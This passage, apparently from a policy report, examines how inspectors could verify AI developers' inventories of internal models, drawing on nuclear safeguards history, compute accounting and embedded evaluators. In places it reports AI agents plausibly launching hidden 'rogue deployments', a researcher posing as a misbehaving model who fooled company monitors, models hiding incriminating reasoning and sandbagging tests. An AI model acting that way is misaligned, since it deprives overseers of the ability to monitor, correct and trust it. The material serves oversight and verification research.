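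Customers of a public product can partly solve this problem because they keep their own copies of their requests and the replies. Any customer could demand proof that the declared model produced a reply, and the developer could not deny receiving the request. With an internal model, the developer controls both the agents that send requests and the servers that answer them.

The developer could record every request and still cheat. It could send a request to both models, log model A's answer and pass model X's answer to the agent. The logged answer would pass a check by rerun or zero-knowledge proof because model A did produce it. Song notes that faking a valid record costs at least as much as running the declared model honestly, so a company trying to save money has no reason to do it. But a developer hiding model X could easily afford to duplicate 0.1% of its requests.

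The developer also has to commit to its answers before it knows which ones the inspector will pick. Otherwise, it could wait for her choice and prepare model A's answers for those requests alone.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic with devices attached to the cables, instead of relying on the developer's records. Inspectors would later sample from these records, which nobody could change by then. A device between the agents and the servers would record the answer that model X sent, so the developer could no longer substitute model A's answer. The device would record only traffic on the cables it is attached to, and finding work done elsewhere is part of checking completeness.

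An inspector could also start from finished work, picking 149 recent changes to the developer's training code and asking for the logged requests that produced each one. If model X wrote a change, the developer would have to find a request that model A answered with the same text, or say that an employee wrote it, in which case the inspector could interview the employee. The developer could try to keep a false copy of its code for inspectors, but that would be much harder than editing a log, because hundreds of engineers use the real code every day. This check would also test the declared use, because it traces a job someone did back to the model. It would miss work that produces no code, such as advising a researcher on which experiment to run next.

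## Finding models that were not declared

An inspector who checks only the models on a developer's list could miss others, much as the IAEA checked only part of a nuclear site in Iraq. Before 1991 the agency sent inspectors twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad, where they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building. Thorne (1992) writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these facilities occupied not much more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about the rest, but the agency had no hard information.

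After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear materials and admit inspectors. The inspectors quickly found most of the fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency already knew about. In July 1991, however, Iraq admitted having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium. It had also worked on three ways to enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. Iraq's earlier declarations were largely accurate about the items they listed, but they omitted a weapons programme.

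The clues to Iraq's undeclared enrichment work came from outside its declarations. Iraq said that a site called Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but inspectors noticed its huge power supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which a transformer factory would not need. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first inspection team left. These proved to be magnets for an enrichment method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. On the second mission, guards stopped the inspectors at the gate of a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

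Few inspectors will ever have such powers, which came from a ceasefire resolution. In training material from PNNL, a US government laboratory, an official who worked on the Iraqi case calls the arrangement "dream conditions for verification". A more widely applicable lesson in the same training material is that anyone who wants to know whether a country's list of nuclear material is complete has to watch what equipment the country is trying to buy.

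According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, the IAEA's member states responded to the Iraqi discovery by negotiating for six years, which led to the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol tells the agency about its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment, its fuel research and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors may enter buildings that supposedly contain no nuclear material and swab them for stray particles of it. But as Kelley (2023) points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the protocol is voluntary, so a country with something to hide can decline it.

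A similar protocol for AI would cover chip orders, cloud rentals and electricity contracts. It would also let inspectors into every hall of a data centre, including any that the developer says it has leased to someone else.

### South Africa's missing years

In South Africa, inspectors had to account for past nuclear activity. The country had run a uranium enrichment plant for more than a decade without international inspection. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material as of 30 September that year. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) calls the resulting investigation unprecedented.

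Measuring the uranium in the stores would not reveal whether someone had already taken some away, so inspectors worked out how much the plant could have made. Enrichment divides natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, and the uranium-235 in the two should add up to the uranium-235 that went in. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team compared the plant's records of feed and product with its operating logs and with electricity consumption figures going back to 1980.

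At first the plant's uranium accounts did not balance. The plant's staff had measured the enriched uranium well but had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the depleted uranium, because it was worth little. Inspectors examined many thousands of records, including technical reports on chemical losses specific to that plant. By the time of the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they had substantially reduced the discrepancy. They concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount.

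That conclusion required knowing how badly the plant had run. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that operational problems had kept the plant's output of weapon-grade uranium below expectations. An inspector who relied on its design capacity might have accused South Africa of hiding uranium it never made.

It also required luck. Safeguards agreements obliged states to keep records for only five years, but many of the South African records went back to the mid-1970s and, as the IAEA put it, "fortunately, had not been destroyed". Staff had never recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental weapons, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. AI developers may likewise think that logs from small experiments and failed training runs are not worth keeping, so a declaration regime would have to specify which logs to keep and for how long.

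The inspectors accounted for South Africa's uranium without learning what it had been used for. In 1992 they visited Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp inside, but they found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear devices there. In March 1993 the president announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. It had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for a test that never took place. The uranium list still appears to have been complete, because technicians had melted down the weapons and returned the uranium to the civilian stores before the safeguards agreement began. A developer could similarly account for all of its computing and still lie about what its models had done.

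### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors use the following sum for a plant or a storage site:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a site handles only sealed, countable items such as fuel rods, the amount of material unaccounted for should be zero. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* says that any other figure indicates a problem that needs investigating, such as an accounting mistake. With powders, liquids and gases, the figure is rarely zero even when everyone is honest, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks to the pipes.

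Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and ends with 115 kg. Then 5 kg is unaccounted for (100 + 800 − 780 − 115). If each of the four measurements has a typical error of 0.5%, the errors are 0.5, 4, 3.9 and 0.6 kg. Independent errors partly cancel out, so their combined typical error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 5.6 kg, and measurement error alone could easily explain the missing 5 kg.

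The inspectors have to decide how large a gap should start an investigation. If they choose twice the typical error, or 11.3 kg, a plant with no theft will set off a false alarm about one year in 44. But a thief who takes 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb, will set off the alarm only about 28% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more thefts but also cause more false alarms. A plant ten times as large with equally good instruments would have a typical error of 56 kg, enough for seven bombs.

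Inspectors can count an AI developer's chips and find out whether any are missing. But they can only estimate how much work the chips do, as with plutonium in nuclear inspections, so a developer can hide an amount of work up to about the estimate's margin of error.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work a developer's chips could have done with the work the developer has declared. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit made an early proposal of this kind. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check the snapshots from a sample of chips against those records. Inspectors would also track chips through the supply chain so that none went missing.

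*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how a data centre would eventually have to demonstrate compliance. It would keep a register of its chips' activities, let inspectors verify the entries, and then show that the chip-hours not accounted for were too few for a violation.

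Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and these achieve 40% of their top speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours available | 216 million |
| Work the chips could have done | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
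| Work the developer declared and inspectors confirmed | 2.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Unexplained work | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5% |
| The same gap in chips | 5,000 chips running for all 90 days |

The gap is larger than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk, but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The inspector could therefore rule out an undeclared training run that reaches California's threshold, at least on these chips and in these 90 days. To rule out one that reaches the EU's, she would have to shrink the gap to about 3%. As a company grows, the same percentage error leaves a larger gap, while the thresholds stay fixed. With a million chips, she would need 3% for California's threshold and 0.3% for the EU's.

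### Where the error comes from

The 40% is the least certain number in the example. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of its top speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the code. If the developer's engineers secretly reached 45%, they would finish the declared work early and could do another 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining time. That is nearly four times the European threshold, yet the declared work would still appear to account for all the chips' time.

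A cautious inspector might assume that good engineers reach 50%. A developer that reached only 40% would then be unable to explain a fifth of its chip-hours, even if it had declared everything. Inspectors in South Africa avoided this mistake by studying how the plant had actually run. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what is achievable in practice from similar jobs on similar machines. They also suggest helping slow developers reach that speed, perhaps for a fee, since the developers would save money. Leading companies might not welcome engineering advice from their inspectors.

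Inspectors could also estimate how much computation each chip does by metering the power it draws and multiplying that by the number of operations it does per unit of energy. But that number changes with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and the weather. Meta noticed that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because redoing them can be quicker than fetching a stored answer. A developer could therefore claim that hidden work was repeated calculation, unless the rules limited how much repetition it could report.

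Inspectors could also look for the pattern of power use that each declared job should produce, and count only the hours that match. Scher and Thiergart think a well-funded government could probably fool a test based on power alone, although temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn the right patterns. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside, which could carry a model's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. This could prevent hidden training without access to code, but it would not stop a hidden model from answering questions.

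Using a finished model takes far less computing than training one. A model with a trillion weights needs roughly 2 × 10¹² FLOP to process a token if it uses all its weights. The 5% gap would therefore be enough for about 7.8 trillion tokens over the 90 days. If each AI agent processed 10 million tokens a day, the developer could run more than 8,000 undeclared agents. For an inventory of internal models, the possibility of such undeclared use is a more serious weakness than the possibility of a hidden training run.

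### Six layers of checks

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer could in principle check both declared and undeclared work on a large scale, so a developer would have to evade all six.

| Layer | What it might reveal about undeclared work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Jobs that appear in the chips' signed records but not in the declaration | Current chips are probably hackable |
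| Devices that tap the network | Traffic between chips that no declared job explains | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | More work than the declared jobs need | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | A project that some employees know about | A small project needs few people |
| Interviews with staff | Answers that conflict with the declaration | Loyal employees may lie |
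| National intelligence | Secret data centres and chip purchases | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence |

Most of the technical layers are years from being ready, and replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The layers that depend on people could start sooner.

The six layers mostly examine machines and people, but an inspector could also look for text written by an undeclared model in a declared model's training data. Developers train models partly on text written by other models. Baker and colleagues suggest asking a developer to show where a random sample of its training data came from and, for synthetic data, to provide the program that generated it. An inspector might pick 1,000 machine-written passages and ask the developer which model on the list wrote each one. If no listed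 model could have written some of the passages, the developer either bought them or has a model it did not declare. This test would work best for finding an undeclared research model that helps train its successors, which is one of the models outsiders most want to know about.

### Chips that are not in the count

All these calculations depend on the inspector knowing about every chip. Baker and colleagues prefer tracking chips to tracking electricity or cooling water, which have too many other uses. Advanced AI chips are specialised, so inspectors can track them without monitoring much else.

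Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a search for a single enormous building could fail even if none of the sites were well hidden. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips there. They could then visit the declared sites, count the chips again and install cameras to check that none were removed. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, published in 2026, says that this could begin almost immediately with current technology.

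Servers could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location. However, each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and somebody who extracted the key could reply from another machine where the chip is supposed to be while the real chip worked elsewhere.

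Krawec imagines a "Hardware Inventory Report" in which developers or data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, memory and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body can demand one. A national government could demand one from companies on its territory.

Rented chips need a separate check because they belong to somebody else. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies that own large clusters and companies that use them would both make declarations, which an inspector could compare. If a cloud provider declares that it rented 20,000 chips to a developer that declared only 15,000, one of them is wrong. A developer could evade this check by renting through a friendly company, renting in a country outside the scheme, or splitting its rentals among several providers so that each rental falls below the reporting threshold.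 Providers would therefore have to know who their customers really were, and the inspector would have to add up each customer's rentals across all providers.

### The copied disk

This kind of accounting stops working when a model is stored but not running. Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, so the file is one terabyte. An engineer copies it onto a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues priced at $90 in 2025, and puts the drive in a desk. The copying may have left an entry in a log, but the developer controls the log. While the drive is in the desk, it uses no power, emits nothing and looks like any other drive.

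A material balance cannot detect an undeclared copy of a model. It works for plutonium because removing 8 kg from a store leaves 8 kg less behind. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks are the same and the balance is zero. The original also still matches the hash in the developer's ledger.

A copy can be detected only when somebody runs it, and even then it may be hard to detect. The weights alone would fill 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice the developer would use two standard servers with 8 chips each. Those 16 chips are 0.016% of the 100,000 in the example, and the 5% gap is large enough for more than 300 such pairs of servers.

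Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, where inspectors could monitor every copy. Limiting the speed of the building's outside connection would help, since sending a terabyte at a megabyte a second takes more than 11 days. These measures are a good defence against outside hackers but a much weaker one against the developer, which owns the building and whose staff could walk out with a drive unless inspectors also controlled the doors. Inspectors would also have to be there before anyone made the first copy.

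### Checking use instead of possession

If inspectors cannot find a model stored on a disk, they might do better to concentrate on large-scale use. A rule against possessing undeclared models would burden honest developers, who would have to search every old drive, while a dishonest developer could ignore it with little risk. Several of the main worries also depend on large-scale use. A company can hardly speed up its research by months with a model it isn't running, and running thousands of agents takes thousands of chips.

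Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. They see an advantage in leaving smaller users alone, because it limits how far governments can intrude. But they acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. Sixteen chips might be enough to search for flaws in an operating system or to help a few people with a weapon. Of the six layers, they think only the chip features and the network taps might catch such small uses.

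Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because a developer can declare a safe model and then use little compute to turn a copy into a dangerous one. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Fine-tuning the trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 417 chip-hours at the speeds in the example. The developer has 216 million chip-hours in the quarter, so the difference would be too small for any plausible meter to detect.

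Distillation takes more compute but still fits in the gap. Suppose the developer has its large model write a trillion tokens and trains a new model with 30 billion weights on them. The writing would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training about 1.8 × 10²³, for a total of 0.7% of the quarter's work. The developer could do this seven times within the 5% gap. It could also truthfully declare the writing as use of the large model and hide only the much smaller training run. The new model would probably be weaker than the large one, but it would take less compute to run and would fit on a single chip.

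Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of capability every year, then after three years the 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the gap would be enough to train a model that once required eight times as much, which is above California's threshold. Faster chips would add to the problem. Baker and colleagues conclude that preventing violations indefinitely at a fixed level of computing or capability is probably not viable. They propose that verification follow the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up.

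Given these objections, checking large-scale use is not enough, but searching for disks is still impractical. It makes sense to require developers to list every model they store, while admitting that inspectors can give real assurance only about large-scale use. The wider rule would still be useful because storing an unlisted model would be a violation, much as any missile found outside the INF Treaty's listed sites was a violation. If an employee handed over a drive containing an unlisted model, investigators would not have to prove that anyone had run it. They would still have to establish whether the developer had lied, since a copy could exist, and even run, without the developer's knowledge.

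## What inspectors can see and what developers keep secret

Most ways of finding an undeclared model require an outsider to inspect the company from the inside, and even an honest company has reasons to refuse. Governments have resisted much less intrusive inspections. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site, and each visit would also be a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, but the United States wanted seven. The two countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

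Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the security magazine War on the Rocks, recommends that anyone designing checks on AI study this episode. The numbers three and seven were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither came from a seismologist.

### How inspection can defeat itself

Daley builds on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who wanted to know why arms control is so rare. Their argument has five steps:

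1. A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can tell whether its rival is keeping to them.
2. If the rival could do forbidden work in the same buildings as permitted work, watching from outside is not enough, and inspectors have to go in.
3. Inspectors who see enough to rule out the forbidden work will also see other things, including weaknesses that their government could exploit in a war.
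4. A state will refuse an agreement if it expects to lose more from this exposure than it gains from the limits.
5. An agreement is therefore possible only if some amount of access is enough for one side and tolerable for the other. Often no such amount exists.

The second step explains why some weapons are easier to limit than others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of commercial secrets to find out which. Daley puts AI between the two. A big data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. Checking a model inventory is closer to inspecting a fermenter, because inspectors need to know what the chips were doing and for whom.

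Daley tests the third step on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. The answers would also show how quickly the country could put more chips to work and which sites support its security agencies. An inventory of models would also reveal secrets. If a company's list showed five new models in March and only two of them still in training by June, a competitor would learn that three ideas had probably failed, even if the list described none of the models.

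Daley thinks better AI could make the problem worse. A monitor's software could combine routine compliance reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and power use to work out a laboratory's schedule. The inspected state also has to worry about what future software will find in the data it hands over today, so it discloses less. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more access. This loop is plausible, but nobody has observed it with AI because no such agreement exists. Daley also concedes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to sign an agreement.

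The argument is weaker for companies than for states because its third step depends on the inspector working for the rival. A developer's rivals are other developers, but its inspector can be a regulator or a non-profit that sells no models. Such an inspector can see a great deal without doing much harm, provided she keeps it confidential and doesn't take a job with a competitor. Publishing what she saw would do more harm, because competitors could read it.

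### Ways to show less

Managed access is a set of rules that let inspectors settle a question while the inspected party protects unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, a host facing inspection over a suspected violation may clear papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present, and it may let the inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter instead of showing them all. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way, since it could otherwise use managed access to refuse inspection.

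Inspecting projects at random would suit AI companies well. Suppose a developer has 40 research projects, two of which use an undeclared model. An inspector who examines 10 projects at random has a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two, and she learns nothing about the other 30. But she has to be sure that there are only 40 projects, so she needs a complete list of projects to check the developer's list of models.

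Covers like those used on warheads under New START are simpler, but they work only because the inspector wants to know the number of warheads and can count them with the covers on. An inspector can't observe a model's capabilities and uses in this way. The closest equivalents to covers are the cryptographic methods described earlier, such as zero-knowledge proofs, and these apply only to work that the developer has recorded.

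A third method uses a machine to examine secret information and show the inspector only the result. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons were built. A detector would measure the radiation from a sealed container, and a computer would check whether the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector would see only a green or a red light. Scientists built prototypes, but the governments never put the system into use.

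Such a machine is as hard for both sides to trust as the computer used to rerun a model's answers. One remedy that might work for either device is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and repeated questions can reveal nearly everything. Suppose a rival knows only that a training run used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The rival could find the total to within about half a percent by asking ten times whether it was above a chosen figure, halving the range on a logarithmic scale each time. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone may ask them. Daley wants designers to test for this kind of leak, and he wants the inspected party to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. He considers it still conjecture whether any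 system could guarantee this against a hostile state.

The INF Treaty's permanent inspectors avoided some of these problems by staying outside the factories. From 1988 to 2001, up to 30 Americans lived beside the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia, and up to 30 Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk was making the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20. The Americans could not enter the plant, so what happened inside remained a Soviet secret. They watched the gates, measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed missile canisters as they left. They could also have up to eight canisters opened each year. Even with these limits, the two sides disagreed in 1990 over how the Americans would use the X-ray machine, and during the dispute the Soviets sent out several missiles without an X-ray.

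Inspectors could monitor missile production by watching the factory gate because a missile is useless until it leaves the factory. But a company can deploy an AI model internally without ever releasing it, so inspectors have to be inside the company to learn about that use.

### The first evaluators inside

Embedded evaluators, a recent idea, are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Since 2025 several developers have tried giving outsiders wider access, and the terms of that access are good evidence of what companies will show voluntarily.

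When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it asked the company to confirm an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its conclusions would depend. It used a similar checklist that summer when Anthropic asked it to review a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the second checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

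METR's list for Anthropic has ten main items. Among other things, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, that it had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and that METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best seen inside the company. METR also asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, so that an employee who knew an answer was wrong could object.

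METR then tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not read them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it may teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company did not know its own training history well enough, and there is no sign that it lied. A model inventory would probably contain similar mistakes.

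METR next assessed the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies also let it see private information about how staff used the models. Each company could decide which private evidence METR published but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

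The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking for it. A developer could therefore declare every model use it knew about and still leave one out. METR expects more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

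### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's longest published assessment so far ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

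On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people have desks in Anthropic's offices and company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as an answer to the secrecy problem. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. It had also promised to work with outside evaluators when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

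A developer can redact the evidence for an inspector's conclusions from the published report. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. The redactions covered estimates of progress in algorithms, some key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

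This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, except that secrecy limited outside scrutiny of the inspection rather than the inspection itself. METR saw the sensitive material, but no one else could check METR's work. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It did secure the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. That right is worth copying because readers who know which findings depend on redacted material can at least discount them.

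Access also depended on Anthropic's continued goodwill. Halfway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. An inspector looking for undeclared models would want much the same records, to find out what each block of computing was for. METR also points out that if it criticises a company's redactions, it could lose access in future, a worry that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have.

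### Just under two

During the same visit, METR reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic had published in August and could compare the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

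From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that it would have been more informative to describe this as roughly two than as less than two. The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

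The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A check for correctness would have passed it, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a developer's own declaration. Inventory entries would offer many similar opportunities to mislead. A developer could describe a model as "not widely used by staff" when adoption by one more team would count as wide use, or as "comparable to our public models" when it is at the very top of the range. Entries should therefore give numbers with a range of uncertainty wherever possible, and an inspector should read the internal document behind each entry. In this case an outsider found the discrepancy only because she could read both versions.

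The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the same August report disclosed an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to ship. An inventory would have to include it. The article also reports that Anthropic left the filters off the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. During that period, an inventory entry reading "safeguards on" for the models involved would have been right for most users but wrong for the contractors.

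### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but the access was much narrower than Altman had promised.

Apollo Research, which has the broadest subject, is investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's control during training, testing and internal deployment, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again afterwards. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

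Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such help may make models safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe a developer's declaration.

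The table sets the published terms for Apollo Research and Transluce beside those of METR's earlier projects.

| Evaluator and company | What it could examine | Period | Who chose the material | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5 | Three weeks in 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR, Anthropic | Private evidence on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About ten weeks in 2025 | Anthropic, partly at METR's request | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing |
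| METR, four companies | Their most capable internal models | Early 2026 | The companies | Each company approved the private evidence METR could disclose |
| METR, Anthropic | Internal data, staff interviews and a private risk report | 11 weeks in 2026 | Anthropic, which withdrew one topic | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Four months from late 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
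| Transluce, OpenAI | A "handful" of models, at least one of them internal-only | Six weeks from December 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object mainly to the limits on talking to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to speak to employees and that none can read OpenAI's Slack. Apollo Research may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

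OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says OpenAI is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Four months inside the company is far more than three weeks with a finished model, and no law required OpenAI to offer it, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

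These four groups may not need Slack access for the questions they are studying, since an evaluator can test a model for deception without reading office chat. The lack of access would matter much more when checking whether a developer has declared all its models, because the best way to learn of an undeclared one might be to see two engineers mention it in passing.

If an engineer who is not on the approved list wanted to tell Apollo Research about such a model, Apollo Research would first have to involve OpenAI, so the engineer's employer would know about the conversation. If an approved engineer mentioned the model instead, Apollo Research could publish the fact only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the team could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn what information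 was missing.

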